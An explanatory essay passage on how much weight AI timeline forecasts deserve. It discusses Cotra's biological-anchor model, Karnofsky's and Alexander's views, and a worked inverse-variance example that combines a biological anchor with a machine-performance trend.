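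Forecast dates deserve only a little weight, because they combine all the errors in the bound with errors in the growth rates and in the choice of unit. An albatross is about four times or 114,000 times as efficient as a Boeing 747, depending on the unit, and forecasters have no agreed way to choose a unit for comparing brains with chips. Karnofsky writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI could easily arrive much sooner or later than Cotra's model implies because of factors the model leaves out, such as a breakthrough in algorithms or tasks that AI can't learn by trial and error.

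Alexander makes the best case for giving dates more weight than that. He describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people notice that a forecast is unreliable and go back to assuming nothing unusual will happen. In 2020 many people had no better basis for a date than their own intuition, and Cotra's median of about 2052 was closer to current expectations than an assumption that transformative AI was centuries away. Someone with no other evidence should give even a poor forecast some weight and spread their probability over earlier and later dates.

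Finally, the weight should fall as direct evidence accumulates. Suppose a biological anchor gives 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and a trend in machine performance gives 2030 with a standard deviation of 5. They estimate the same date, so if they are independent, multiplying is the right rule. Each gets a weight proportional to one over its variance:

biological share = (1/225) ÷ (1/225 + 1/25) = 10%

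The combined date is 2032. The change is even clearer in nanotechnology. CBN's researchers have placed pairs of carbon atoms with a 93% success rate, so a forecaster can now learn more from how fast that rate improves than from how fast a bacterium divides.

The danger is overestimating the precision of a direct measurement. Progress on tasks that a computer can score may continue for years while judgement improves more slowly, and nobody yet knows how much judgement a transformative machine needs. If the true standard deviation of the trend is 15 years, the biological anchor's weight rises back to half and the combined date becomes 2040.
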